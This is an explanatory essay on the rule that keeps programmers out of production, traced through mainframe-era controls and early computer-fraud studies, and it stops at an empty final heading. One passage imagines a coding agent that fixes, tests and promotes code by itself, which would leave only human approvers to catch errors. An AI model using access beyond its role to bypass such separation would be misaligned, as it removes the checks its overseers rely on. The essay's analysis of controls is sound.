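# Why developers are kept out of production: the origins of the rule and its bearing on coding agents

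## What does the rule separating developers from production require?

Many organizations have a separation rule that bars whoever writes or changes a program from also putting it into production. Production means the live systems and data that an organization's business runs on, as opposed to the development and test copies where programmers try things out. Moving a program from those copies into production is called promotion, or, in older texts, migration or cataloguing.

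The practice goes back to the mainframe data centers of the 1960s, and auditors now look for it in companies subject to Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the manual for audits of US federal information systems, gives a blunt modern version: programmers should be unable to move code into production, and should have no access to the software or data there. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress.)

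The rule is based on an older accounting principle, segregation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or a fraud. In an accounts office, the clerk who approves a supplier's invoice does not also send the payment. The separation rule extends this principle to programs, on the reasoning that someone who controls the payroll program has about as much control over the payroll as someone who signs the checks.

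### A payroll correction, step by step

Suppose a company's payroll program drops part-hours when it works out overtime. A warehouse worker with two and a half hours of overtime at $30 an hour gets $60 instead of $75. The correction is perhaps one line long. With the separation rule in force, it travels like this:

1. The payroll manager reports the fault and requests the change. Her department answers for whether people get the right pay, and GAO gives this kind of ownership as the reason why users may authorize program changes and programmers may not.
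2. A change manager in the IT department works out what else the correction might disturb and authorizes the work. He may take advice from a change advisory board, a group that assesses proposed changes to live services. The authorization comes before anyone writes code, and it leaves a record to which an auditor can later trace the code.
3. The programmer takes a copy of the program from the program library, the controlled store of production programs. He corrects the line in the development system and runs his own first tests.
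4. A tester who did not write the correction runs the program on invented employees with invented timesheets, because real pay records in a test system would be a risk of their own. Someone from payroll then tries it and signs a user acceptance agreement, a common step according to ISACA's *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Proper Segregation* (2012), an article from the professional association of IT auditors.
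5. The payroll manager and the change manager read the test results and approve this version for release.
6. A release operator, who sits in a different team from the programmer, promotes it.
7. After the release, a reviewer compares the log of promotions with the list of approved changes, and the payroll manager looks over the first pay run.

It matters a good deal what the operator promotes in step six. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which the computer runs but people mostly cannot read. If the programmer hands over a finished executable, the approvers have reviewed the source but cannot easily tell whether it matches what the payroll system runs. *Separating Duties to Meet IT Compliance*, a practitioner's account in Dr. Dobb's, describes shops where developers never build the production executables, control the build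 scripts or release the executables. A production control team does all three, and its tools record at compile time which source each executable came from. The article contrasts these shops with Java and Windows teams that kept control of their own builds and used ad hoc scripts that nobody could repeat elsewhere, so their managers could not show an auditor which source code was running in production.

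### Which kinds of control these steps are

Most of these steps are what auditors call IT general controls, the controls on which all automated processing depends. In its Sarbanes-Oxley guide, the IT Governance Institute (ITGI) groups them under program development, program change, computer operations, and access to programs and data. It separately lists application controls, which are checks built into one business process, such as matching an invoice to an order.

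The payroll program might have its own check, such as refusing any timesheet above 80 hours a week until a supervisor releases it. That check is only as reliable as the general controls around it. A programmer with free access to production could delete the check on Thursday, pay a friend for 120 hours on Friday and put it back on Monday. Anyone who inspected the program on Tuesday would find the check in place.

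Auditors also classify controls by when they act. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing US companies' controls over financial reporting, defines preventive controls as those meant to stop errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls as those meant to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. Blocking the programmer's login to the program library is a preventive control. The log review in step seven is detective, and so is a tool that compares a short fingerprint of the running program with that of the approved one. Either detective control may find an unapproved program only after a pay run has gone out.

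The PCAOB notes that effective control often combines preventive and detective controls. How far a company can rely on detection depends on whether the damage can be undone. It can usually recover an overpayment that it finds a week late, but if someone has wiped the pay records and their backups, finding out a week late is of little use.

### Three requirements that people run together

"Developers have no access to production" can refer to up to three restrictions. The author of a change may not approve it, promote it to production, or hold standing access to live programs or data. Strictly, only the bar on promotion is the separation rule, but it has little effect without the other two.

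Standard-setters list several separate requirements, and a company can meet one and fail the others. In Australia, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021) has separate entries for testing and approving a change before it reaches production, restricting who can implement it there, and limiting who can access the data directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, also has separate entries for dual authorization of changes, privileges in production, and privileges over software libraries.

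Suppose the payroll company only forbids programmers to approve their own changes. The programmer can no longer decide alone how overtime should round, and a second person at least gets a chance to read the line before it affects anyone's pay. But the programmer can still write to the program library. He can get approval for the legitimate correction and then install a version with one extra line, so that the program running is not the one that was approved. He can also skip the request altogether.

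Barring programmers from promoting their own code closes that route, because every change to the library must then go through the release operator, who confirms that it was approved and builds it from the approved source. The operator does not normally judge the code, though. If the approvers overlooked a line that adds $15 a week to the programmer's own pay, the operator will install it. And if the company still lets programmers approve their own code, the approval that the operator checks can be the programmer's own.

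Access to live data is a separate problem, because a programmer who can write to the payroll database can change his own pay rate without altering any program. AUASB treats changes to financial data that bypass the application's transactions as a distinct risk. Removing the programmer's standing access to production blocks such changes. It also stops him from patching the running program in place and from reading his colleagues' salaries.

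The word "standing" leaves room for temporary access in emergencies. If the pay run crashes the night before payday, a programmer who understands the program may need access that night, which can be removed in the morning. GAO accepts emergency changes if the organization strictly controls the access, reviews its use promptly and applies the usual testing and approval soon afterwards.

Even under the access requirement, a programmer with no production account can still act in production through code he wrote. The payroll program reads and writes the pay records every week, and any instruction hidden in it runs with the program's permissions. Locks on the library and the database don't prevent this, so the company depends on the tester and the approvers to catch the instruction by reading and testing the change carefully.

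Someone must also hold the access that programmers lose. Database administrators can read, change or delete anything in their databases, so ISACA would keep them out of programming, security and computer operations. GAO adds that administrators should not run the logging tools or review the logs, since they would be checking their own activity. Under the separation rule, the power to alter payroll records directly passes to people who did not write the payroll program and, ideally, cannot change it.

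ISACA goes further and would have one programmer write the payroll program and another maintain it. It reasons that a programmer who maintains his own program reviews his own code, so neither his mistakes nor anything he planted is likely to be found. It grants that making a single team responsible for both should be efficient.

Many organizations don't have enough staff for even the basic version. A company with one programmer has nobody else to promote his work, unless it trains someone such as an accountant to do it. Auditors then look for a compensating control, which limits the harm when the expected control is absent. GAO suggests supervisory review or later monitoring of the audit records, and its auditors check that management approved the exception and accepted the remaining risk. In the payroll case, the programmer might promote his own correction while the finance director receives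 an automatic monthly list of every change and compares it with the requests. This replaces a preventive control with a detective one, so up to a month of wrong pay could go out before the director checks the list. It also works only if the programmer cannot edit the list.

The rule requires the least of firms that buy simple payroll software and never alter it. AUASB marks the controls over application changes as not applicable to them, and the auditor would just verify that no source code is installed.

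### What the rule is supposed to stop

ISACA names fraud, sabotage and undiscovered errors as the main risks. A programmer commits fraud by changing a program or its data to steal money or hide the theft, and sabotage by deliberately damaging or disabling programs, data or the service they provide. A programmer can also introduce an error through carelessness, by putting a faulty or untested change into live use.

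GAO lists much the same results of poor segregation of duties: erroneous or fraudulent transactions, improper program changes, and damaged or destroyed computer resources. Both arguments are about the opportunity for harm. ISACA's article explains how a programmer with too much access could do harm, but it gives no figures for how often programmers have done so or how often the rule stopped them.

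As a defense against fraud and sabotage, the separation rule assumes that two people would have to collude. The programmer who wants his extra $15 a week must either slip the line past the approvers or recruit one of them, and anyone he approaches may refuse or report him. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces NIST's text on dual authorization, which calls for two qualified people to approve and implement a change and holds both accountable. The text also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion less likely.

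The assumption can fail without collusion. PCAOB also lists improper management override as a way around controls, and an IT director with authority over both the programmer and the release operator may tell the operator to install the program. Sharing a password can also defeat the rule. If the programmer knows the operator's login, one person can fill both roles even though the organization chart separates them. This is why AUASB counts requiring users to log in with their own credentials as a control in itself.

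Careless errors are different because they don't require collusion. A second person helps only if he knows enough to notice the fault and actually looks. The NIST text requires both people to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what was approved. But if a programmer and a tester misread the overtime policy in the same way, they will both pass the wrong correction, and the release operator will promote it with complete paperwork.

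All of this guidance is about people. GAO defines a programmer as a person who designs, codes, tests, debugs and documents programs. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands, edits files and calls tools with some independence. Given the payroll manager's complaint, a coding agent could find the faulty line, correct it, run the tests and, if its login allowed it, promote the result to production. The agent would then be doing the work of the programmer, the tester and the release operator, and only the people who approve changes and those who check them afterwards could catch a bad one.

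## Why did mainframe data centers separate programmers from operators?

Before computers, a company protected its books partly by having many people keep them. One clerk posted an order to the customer's account, another recorded the goods leaving the warehouse, and a third added up the day's sales. Their records had to agree, so if a clerk left a friend's order off the customer accounts, someone would soon notice that the accounts didn't match the sales figures.

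A mainframe, the large central computer that handled an organization's data processing, could do all three jobs at once. Price Waterhouse's *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, a booklet written for IBM, traces one order through the IBM 305 RAMAC, an early computer that stored records on disks. An operator fed in a punched card. The machine found the customer and the stock item, printed the invoice, reduced the stock, added the sale to the customer's balance and updated the sales figures. The invoice was the only paper it had to produce, and each new balance erased the old one.

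So the clerks no longer checked one another, and a small staff ran the machine that had replaced them. Davis (1968), in *Auditing & EDP*, warned accountants that this concentration left a company open to fraud if one person both understood the processing and could easily get at the programs. (EDP is electronic data processing. Gordon Davis, a professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the book with a task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.)

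The accountants' solution was to divide the work again in a different way. Under Price Waterhouse's proposal, some people would originate the data, others would process it, and others would review the results. The people who ran the machine would have no part in starting or authorizing transactions.

IBM's *Document and Accounting Controls* (1961) gives an example of how this worked. The marketing department wants to raise the price of pea soup from $5.956 to $6.001, so it sends the machine room a signed request. The machine room enters the new price and prints a register showing the old and new figures, and a copy goes back to marketing for approval. The machine room could still enter the wrong price, but marketing would probably notice.

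Price Waterhouse pointed out that an error in a program distorts every transaction until somebody notices, whereas an error in processing one item affects only that transaction. The firm therefore wanted supervisors to test and approve each program change before the machine used it. It worried about accidental changes as well as deliberate ones.

### Davis's four jobs

By mid-1967 more than half of the computers that US-based companies had in place were less than three years old, so many auditors were meeting these problems for the first time. Davis gave them a scheme of four functions to look for:

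- A systems analyst studies what information a department needs and designs the procedure.
- A programmer turns the design into code, tests it and documents it.
- A computer operator runs the finished program from written instructions.
- A control clerk or control group checks that the department has processed all the data accurately.

Davis thought a company could usually let the same people do analysis and programming, but he did not want anyone who did either job to run the machine too. He cited two frauds by people who had both programmed and operated computers. He also wanted to keep operators away from the full program documentation, because an operator who understood a program had a better chance of changing it without permission.

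He also argued that, apart from preventing fraud, separating the four jobs may make the department more efficient because they require different levels of skill. An analyst needed the broadest background and a programmer somewhat less, while an operator needed less training than either. A company that had its programmers mount tapes was paying for skill it wasn't using.

Larger companies divided the work further, with size measured by Davis as the monthly rent on a company's equipment. His chart for installations renting for under $5,000 a month has one group of analyst-programmers and a separate group of operators. Between $5,000 and $15,000, analysts and programmers are separate, and there is a control clerk. Above $25,000, there is also a tape librarian and a control group. Davis conceded that in very small installations the same people developed programs and ran the machine, though he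 thought this undesirable in most cases.

### A payroll run in a closed shop

Under this division, a data center was a closed shop, where programmers handed in their work and only operators ran the machine. The operators processed work in batches, so a whole week's timesheets, for example, went through the payroll program together.

The payroll department counted the timesheets and sent them over with a batch control ticket. IBM's 1961 manual describes this ticket as a slip recording the number of documents and their serial numbers. A keypunch operator typed the hours onto cards. An operator then typed the hours again on a verifying machine, which locked its keyboard if the two versions differed. The control clerk logged the batch and its totals.

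The payroll records were on magnetic tape, in a room that the tape librarian controlled. The librarian issued last week's tape only if the day's work order called for it, and wrote down who had authorized the release. The computer operator mounted the tape, loaded the program and ran the job.

Then the control clerk checked the totals. If the old tape showed $400,000 of pay for the year so far and this week's pay came to $20,000, the new tape had to show $420,000. The clerk also read the log of what the operator had typed at the console, returned any errors to the payroll department, and supervised distribution of the output.

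The programmer has no part in this. He would have to get an altered payroll program past the operator to run it, and he would need the tape from the librarian to access the pay records.

The operator and the librarian now had the access that the programmer had lost, and IBM's *Data Security Controls and Procedures* (1976) deals with each of them. An operator has to be able to do almost anything at the machine, because jobs fail in unpredictable ways. IBM therefore proposed accounting for everything he handled, including the input, the printed forms and the computer time. Someone would compare the jobs in the system's log with those on the work order. Critics objected that an operator had enough access to defeat the log. IBM replied that doing so would leave discrepancies, but admitted that they might be hard to find.

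The tape librarian could destroy a tape, though not read its data just by handling it. IBM wanted the tape library to be a closed room that only the librarian could enter, with a log of every movement and an occasional inventory by management. It also discouraged the common practice of leaving jobs in a basket for the operators, because an operator who received a job in person could check that the name on it matched the person handing it over.

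### Keeping accounts of the program library

A closed shop controlled who ran programs more than what the programs contained, and by 1976 IBM thought companies had left programming badly undercontrolled. Companies had carried over their bookkeeping controls from paper, but programming was new with the computer and had no earlier controls to carry over. IBM considered this an acceptable risk when there were few programmers and each worked on a small machine with the data for a single job, but by 1976 many programs shared one machine and its databases.

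By then, according to the manual, programmers often started a change without anyone's explicit approval. The same programmer usually wrote, tested and maintained a program, and could sometimes run it on the organization's real data. IBM didn't condemn these habits in every case, but it wanted managers to decide consciously whether the efficiency was worth the risk.

Its own proposal was to treat the program library like any other file of business records, such as the list of suppliers that a company pays. The procedure goes roughly like this:

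1. Managers give the ability to change a program and the authority to approve the change to different people. The department that uses the program authorizes the change, and the programming manager approves it as well.
2. Staff log every change to the library. Each entry refers to the authorization, so that a reader can trace the change to one programmer and the managers who approved it.
3. Every day, a utility program counts the programs in each section of the library, or sublibrary. Yesterday's number plus additions minus deletions should equal today's number.
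4. Once a month, or sooner if the counts disagree, someone compares the names of the programs in the library with the list of what should be there and traces any difference to the log.
5. Reviewers compare some of the code with what the managers authorized. New programs are long but rare, so reviewers can read a part of each one. Changes are short but frequent, so reviewers take a sample and read each sampled change in full.
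6. Someone compares the current library or program with an earlier version and looks for an authorization to explain each difference.

Suppose a small company has two sublibraries, and the log shows three additions and three deletions since yesterday:

| Sublibrary | Yesterday | Added | Deleted | Expected today | Counted today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 40 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 43 |
| Billing | 25 | 0 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
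| Whole library | 65 | 3 | 3 | 65 | 65 |

The total for the whole library is right, but payroll has one program too many and billing has one too few. When the staff compare the lists of names, they find a billing program in the payroll section with no log entry to explain it. Most likely somebody filed it in the wrong place. The staff would have missed it if they had counted only the whole library.

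To detect changes within a program, which a count of programs would miss, IBM suggested counting the instructions in each source program and the bytes in each executable. If the approved overtime program is 6,200 bytes long and the one in the library is 6,248, somebody has added something. But a programmer who changes an hourly rate from 15 to 75 replaces only one digit, so the length stays the same. Only a comparison with the earlier version, or a reviewer who happens to sample that change, would find it.

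These daily counts therefore catch accidents more reliably than they catch a careful thief. A misfiled or half-copied program will usually change a count, but a programmer who knows how the counts work can alter a program without changing them.

### What programmers could still reach

IBM also set out what access each job required. A programmer developing new applications normally needed a test system, test data and the test output, but not the live system or live data.

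IBM was more lenient with maintenance programmers, who fixed and updated programs already in use. They might need live data, and occasionally the live system, to find out what had gone wrong. The department that owned the data would decide how much of it the programmer could see. IBM expected this to be harmless in most cases, and noted that a programmer who sees more of the data will find the fault more easily.

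After the repair, the programmer and the users tested the program, and the users also retested the parts that weren't supposed to have changed. The development managers then compared the old program, the new program and the change order to make sure the programmer had done what they asked and nothing else. IBM took this care because even a maintenance programmer who wrote the original program no longer understands it as well as he once did, so a simple repair can easily introduce a new fault.

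This is looser than GAO's present-day rule: IBM was prepared to let some programmers in, provided that somebody checked what they had done.

### Does the running program match its source?

All this reading and comparing depends on the source code on file matching the program that the machine is running. On a mainframe this was often doubtful, because programmers could fix a program quickly with a patch, a small change made directly in the machine's numeric instructions. After a patch, the source no longer described what the program did.

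Davis treated limiting patches as good housekeeping. One programmer has trouble understanding another's patches, he wrote, so an installation might allow perhaps three before requiring the programmer to correct the source and rebuild the program from it. He also described an insurance company whose skilled programmer had left without documenting his work. Soon afterwards, the state insurance authority asked for the formulas used to calculate agents' commissions. The computer had been paying those commissions for years, but nobody at the company knew the formulas, and a consultant spent three months recovering them from the executable.

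Nobody in that story was dishonest, but an extra payment hidden in the commissions program would have been just as hard to find.

The controls described so far only partly solve this. Price Waterhouse suggested that supervisors or auditors keep a control copy of each approved program and compare it with the one in use. The comparison would expose a patch made after approval, but not hidden instructions in an executable that the programmer had supplied and that never matched the approved source, because the control copy would contain the same instructions. Counting has the same weakness, because the source count and the executable count can both be correct even though the executable came from different source code.

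A more reliable method is for someone other than the programmer to build the executable from the approved source, as the production control teams in the Dr. Dobb's account did. The program librarian then builds the production program as well as storing it.

### When software took over from the locked room

Much of this custody was physical at first. A program on cards or tape was fairly safe from tampering while it sat in a cabinet. Price Waterhouse saw that disks would weaken this protection, because a program stored inside the computer could be altered while the machine was running a different task. Terminals weakened it further, because by the early 1970s programmers could use them to edit programs and submit jobs without going through the librarian or an operator.

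The operating systems of the time did little to protect one user's data from another. *The Beginning of Data Security* (Williams and Schrager, 2012) reprints two papers that Barry Schrager wrote in 1974 as manager of a security project at SHARE, an association of IBM's mainframe customers. At the project's first meeting, in December 1972, members disagreed on some requirements, but none was satisfied with the "non-existent" security in OS/MVT, a widely used IBM operating system. Schrager had seen the results at the University of Illinois in Chicago, where students were deleting and changing the research data of graduate students and faculty.

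Separate computers for development and live work would have helped, but Schrager reported that most installations couldn't afford them. Programmers wrote and tested their code on the same machine that held the live databases.

His group asked IBM for a central record of who could use which files and programs, and under what conditions. The operating system would check this record at each request. The group also asked for a way to restrict access to a file to one designated program, a restriction that David Clark and David Wilson later built into a formal model. IBM introduced an access-control product, RACF, in 1976, but Schrager thought it met very few of the group's requirements. In particular, it did not protect files by default, so a file stayed open until someone restricted it. He wrote a rival product that protected files by default, and its commercial version, ACF2, went into development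 in 1978.

General Motors used both products. According to Williams and Schrager, its Delco division had protected about 3% of its data after 18 months with RACF, while its Pontiac division protected all of its data within three months of installing ACF2. ACF2 was Schrager's own product, so the comparison deserves little weight. The Delco figure matters more because it suggests how much data a large company could leave unprotected even after buying a product to protect it.

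An access-control product could enforce the separation rule by letting programmers read the production library while allowing only the release staff to write to it. It could not check whether the program they installed was the approved one. Library software handled that side of the work. Panvalet and Librarian stored source programs and tracked their versions. Endevor, a later product, also managed approvals and the movement of programs from test to production, and could record which source an executable came from. Together, these products automated much of the logging, comparing and safekeeping that IBM had described as clerical work.

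### How much was economics and how much distrust?

Data centers would probably have separated programmers from operators even if every programmer had been honest, because computer time was expensive. Most companies rented their computers, and in the 1950s an extra shift on an IBM machine raised the rent by about half. A programmer diagnosing a fault at the console kept the machine from doing paid work. Operators cost less than programmers, and many had already learned similar work in the punched-card rooms. Companies with smaller, cheaper computers were less strict about the division, as one would expect if money was the main reason for it.

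Companies that adopted the rest of the system did so to gain control, and it cost them money. Hiding program documentation from operators or counting programs every day saves nothing. IBM listed fifteen functions that different people should perform, but accepted that many organizations were too small to divide the work so finely. When control became too expensive, companies often went without it, as the SHARE members did when they let programmers work on the live machine.

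These controls were meant mostly to guard against mistakes. IBM held, without giving figures, that accidents cause the most total damage because they happen more often than deliberate acts, though each deliberate act does more harm. Schrager similarly expected logs of program changes to be more useful for finding and undoing errors than for catching culprits.

IBM went further and argued that supervision close enough to catch errors would also protect adequately against other threats. That seems too optimistic, since an honest mistake isn't designed to get past the checks, but the programmer who changes 15 to 75 may have chosen that change because it doesn't alter the byte count.

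IBM and Schrager both thought that programmers could also benefit from the controls. IBM wrote that personnel controls should mainly protect employees from failure, temptation and suspicion. Schrager had seen that after a breach, colleagues often presumed that the programmers who maintained the system were guilty. A log that tied each change to one person would clear the others.

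## What did early computer frauds show about programmers?

Managers who kept programmers away from the machine could soon point to a real fraud. On October 18, 1966, the Minneapolis Tribune ran a front-page story about Milo Arthur Bennett, a 23-year-old programmer, headlined "Computer Expert Accused of Fixing His Bank Balance". *The Story of the First White Hat Hacker*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, calls the story the earliest press report of a computer crime.

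Bennett worked for a contractor that installed and managed a new checking-account system for the National City Bank of Minneapolis. He had overdrawn his own account at the bank by $334. The bank's staff relied on a report of exceptions, such as overdrawn accounts, instead of looking through every balance, and Bennett patched the program so that the report ignored his account. A patch like this needs only one extra test, which skips the line if the account number is Bennett's.

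He did not change the balance, so anyone who looked it up would have seen the debt. Bennett told himself that he would replace the money before anyone noticed, but by September 1966 he owed $1,357. Then the computer failed, the bank temporarily went back to processing by hand, and the staff found the overdraft. Bennett confessed to the FBI, reportedly repaid the bank and received a suspended sentence.

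Davis described what appears to be the same fraud in 1968, without naming the programmer or the bank. His programmer also worked for a company that serviced a bank, patched the overdraft report and was caught when a breakdown forced someone to prepare the report by hand. Davis adds that the man sometimes worked as the computer operator and inserted the patch during one of those shifts. BRG doesn't mention him operating the machine. Davis also has the programmer patch the report before overdrawing his account, whereas in BRG's version he is already in debt. A 1972 Time magazine article, quoted in Zeltser's *Early Discussions of Computer Security in the Media* (2006), confirms the name, the bank and the year but doesn't resolve either difference.

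Whether Bennett operated the machine himself matters because the closed shop was supposed to prevent programmers from doing that. If he did, as Davis says, a closed shop would have forced him to get his patch past an operator. If he instead put the extra test into the program before the operators received it, they would have run it without knowing. Davis wrote much closer to the events, but he was also using the case to argue for separate operators.

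Davis's other example is a former timekeeper who had moved into data processing, where he both programmed and ran the computer. He manipulated the payroll data in his own favor without changing the control totals. Davis doesn't explain how, but the timekeeper could have taken one hour from each of five colleagues and added five to his own timesheet. The total hours would stay the same. If everyone earned the same rate, the total pay would too, and the control clerk would see nothing wrong.

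### What GAO found in federal agencies

Two anecdotes can't show how often programmers stole. GAO made an early attempt to gather more evidence in *Computer-Related Crimes in Federal Programs*, published in April 1976. It asked federal investigators for cases in which someone had deliberately caused a loss or made a personal gain through the design, use or operation of a computer system. GAO counted the paperwork around the computer as part of the system, so a case involving a false claim form qualified.

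The agencies had no category for computer crime, so their staff searched old files and relied on memory to find cases. Watts (1981), a GAO official, said in the talk *Computer-Related Fraud* that the main sources were the memories of FBI agents, prosecutors and other investigators. GAO collected 69 cases, with losses of about $2.2 million. The average loss was about $44,000 in the cases where GAO could establish one, but a few large thefts raised that average. Taber (1978), in *On Computer Crime (Senate Bill S. 240)*, calculated a median of $6,749 from the same list. He also reported that three of the Air Force's cases had not involved computers.

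At least 50 of the 69 offenders were users of the systems, with limited technical knowledge, rather than programmers, operators or analysts. About 62% of the cases involved false input. In one, a supervisory clerk entered fictitious welfare claims for her accomplices and processed more than $90,000 before an anonymous caller reported her. She did not need to change the program, because it paid whatever claims she entered.

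Another 23% of the cases involved altering or destroying programs or records. GAO did not say how many of these offenders had changed a program, and the category also includes sabotage and changes to personnel files. Watts gives the example of a serviceman who used a terminal to raise his own efficiency rating and won a promotion as a result.

GAO nevertheless named poor separation of duties as one of the two commonest weaknesses, along with poor physical control over facilities and supplies. It examined 12 cases closely and found that inadequate separation had been a major weakness in seven. The duties it described were mostly not programming duties:

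- In a benefits program, one representative certified that people were eligible and also prepared the data that made the computer issue their coupons. He approved accomplices and sent them coupons, and nobody reviewed his claims.
- The manager of a small computer center could write its procedures, change them and bypass its controls with little or no review. He sold private information about citizens for an estimated $48,000.

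The benefits case involves the same problem as a clerk who both approves an invoice and pays it. Keeping programmers out of production would not have stopped the man in the benefits case, because he never worked on a program.

One of GAO's cases does concern programmers. A federal installation barred them from running the computer without their division chief's approval. Operators who wanted to help them test let them in without checking for approval, and even started the equipment for them. One programmer used the time to write programs he hoped to sell. He stole computer time, but GAO did not report that he changed any of the agency's programs or records.

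GAO's evidence is therefore good support for segregation of duties in general but weak support for the separation rule. It also shows the risk of relying on written rules, since in seven of the 12 cases the organization had a control or procedure that its staff did not enforce.

### Three altered programs among 119 frauds

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which had published Davis's book, tried a different method and surveyed companies that might have been robbed. For its *Report on the Study of EDP-Related Fraud* (1984), a task force sent questionnaires to 9,405 banks and 1,232 insurance companies, which could reply anonymously. About 55% of the banks and 69% of the insurers replied.

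The task force counted a case only if someone used a computer to commit or hide a deliberate deception that could affect a company's financial statements. It left out sabotage and stolen computer time, so GAO's moonlighting programmer would not have qualified. Of the 5,127 banks that replied, 105 reported fraud, and each described one case. After dropping cases that didn't fit the definition, the task force had 85 bank cases and 34 insurance cases.

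The bank cases break down as follows, by the offender's job and the amount manipulated:

| Offender | Under $25,000 | $26,000–$100,000 | Over $100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Managers | 7 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Computer staff | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Tellers | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Others | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The computer staff include operators as well as programmers. Clerks were also the largest group in the insurance cases, with 21 of the 34, but supervisors committed most of the larger frauds there. Offenders in both industries usually entered false transactions or tampered with genuine ones. Only three of the 119 offenders, all in banks, had made unauthorized changes to a program.

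One of the 39 cases the task force published is almost a repeat of Bennett's. A bank's data processing manager changed the checking programs so that the overdraft report never listed his own overdraft, though its total was still correct. He also stopped the computer from printing his statement and removed his checks from the files before anyone filmed them. He ran up $40,000 this way over six and a half years, until internal auditors found it by running their own software on the bank's files.

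Another programmer used a terminal to change a bank's cash management program, which reported customers' spare funds for transfer to another bank. The task force thought he had probably credited the money to his own account. The scheme involved $600,000 but lasted less than a month, because the transfers overdrew customers' accounts and the customers disputed them. He got no money out of the bank, but his case counts as one of the largest because the task force measured cases by the amount manipulated.

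Two more programmers stole by changing account balances:

- One of them also worked as an operator. He wrote a program that moved money from inactive accounts to his own, and mailed the customers false statements. He took $25,000 in 13 months, until a customer whose false statement had gone astray came in to ask for one.
- The other used a standard utility program to move $10,000 from customers' savings into his account. The bank was converting its systems at the time and routinely let programmers into the computer room. Auditors noticed a $10,000 withdrawal from an account that had held $3 the day before.

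All four men had access to live programs or live data. The separation rule would have hindered the three programmers, but the data processing manager could probably have overridden it.

The table doesn't show that programmers were more honest than clerks. AICPA gave no staff numbers, so nobody can work out a rate for each job. A bank employs many more clerks and tellers than programmers, and thirteen cases could be a lot for a small department.

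### Donn Parker's case files

Most of the alarming figures of the 1970s came from Donn Parker's collection of cases. Parker was drafting rules of professional conduct for computer specialists when he read about Bennett in the Tribune. He interviewed Bennett, wrote a report on the case and then collected others, partly with money from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

Parker collected cases of "computer abuse", a broader category than fraud. Nycum's *Legal Problems of Computer Abuse* defines it as intentional acts involving computers in which someone gained or could have gained, or a victim lost or could have lost. By 1975 the collection held 381 incidents. According to Taber, 145 of them involved fraud or theft and 66 were physical attacks on computers, including four shootings.

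Taber, a programmer at IBM, was writing against a Senate bill that would have made unauthorized use of a computer a federal crime. Becker, in *The Investigation of Computer Crime*, cited him as an example of the computer people who ridiculed the subject. But Taber had read more than 70 of Parker's newer case files, and many of his criticisms are specific.

He found that the files consisted mostly of newspaper clippings. In one of them, two "computer experts" had supposedly stolen billions of dollars' worth of time on a famous research computer. They were in fact a terminal repairman and a maintenance technician who had used a much smaller machine to keep an inventory of stolen electronics. A later report valued the computer time at less than $2,000.

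Parker had verified only 77 of the 381 earlier incidents, and two of the verified cases later turned out to be fictitious. The loss figures were also odd. SRI's total for 1966 was $300, although Bennett alone had overdrawn $1,357 by that September. Parker may have recorded Bennett's case under another year or at a lower amount. The accumulated total jumped from $64 million in 1975 to $280 million by mid-1978.

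Nycum, who worked with Parker, described a wider range of sources, including interviews with victims and offenders, police and auditors' reports, and trial transcripts. Parker told a California Senate committee in 1979 that the collection was biased and incomplete, but he still thought it gave a lower bound on the problem. Taber reasonably disputed this, since a count that includes invented crimes could be too high.

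The collection also contains little information about programmers in particular. In *The Distribution of Illegal Incident Characteristics* (1980), Heineke tabulated 461 of Parker's cases for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but put all computer employees into one group. Taber held that every study so far had found that the culprits were usually data entry clerks or managers, and seldom programmers.

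Taber accepted only one case as indisputably a computer crime, and it involved an operator. The Flagler Dog Track in Florida used a computer to work out the payoffs on bets. When a race ended before the calculation did, a confederate passed the result to the computer room. The operator stopped the machine, moved some of the losing bets into the count of winners and restarted it. The gang later printed winning tickets to match. A second computer did the same calculation as a check, but the gang threw away its report. The separation rule would not have prevented this fraud, because it leaves the operator at the console.

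### The salami fraud

Stories about thieving programmers often involve fractions of a cent. Suppose a savings account earns $12.347 in interest. The bank can pay only $12.34, which leaves seven-tenths of a cent. A properly written program shares these remainders among the accounts, but a dishonest programmer sends them all to his own. People call this a salami fraud because it takes a thin slice from each customer.

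If the remainders average half a cent, 100,000 accounts yield about $500 each time the bank pays interest. The total interest paid still equals the total due, so the control totals agree, and no customer is likely to complain about half a cent. In theory, this is an ideal fraud for a programmer, and only someone who can change the program can carry it out.

Taber considered it folklore. He wrote that bookkeepers had known about the trick long before computers and guarded against it so well that it was practically impossible. He was also suspicious of a related story in which a programmer short-changes many accounts and collects the money in a false account at the end of the file. The account belongs to a salesman called Zwana in one version and a customer called Zzwicke in another. In every version, the company discovers the fraud when its marketing department picks the first and last names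 on the list for a promotion.

None of the 39 frauds that the AICPA described is a salami fraud. Someone may still have committed one, but the salami fraud shouldn't count as evidence for the separation rule until someone produces a documented case. It would also be easier to detect than in the stories. The stolen money has to go into an account, and an auditor who recalculated the interest on the programmer's own account would find that it had received far too much.

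### Equity Funding

The largest fraud in these debates was at Equity Funding, an insurance company, and was exposed in 1973. AICPA put it at $200 million. GAO's *Computer Crime and Abuse* (1978) evidently describes the same case without naming the company. In its account, the company used a computer to record insurance policies on people who didn't exist, then sold the policies to other companies.

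People disputed whether this was a computer crime, since a company could also invent policyholders on paper, though the computer presumably made it easier to invent many of them. The company's own management directed the fraud. Taber pointed out that the officers had authorized this use of the computer, so the Senate bill's ban on unauthorized use would not have covered it.

The separation rule has the same gap, because managers who want false policies can order their staff to write, approve and run the program. Only someone outside the managers' control, such as an auditor who writes to the people named on the policies, has a good chance of finding out that those people don't exist.

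### Did most program frauds go undetected?

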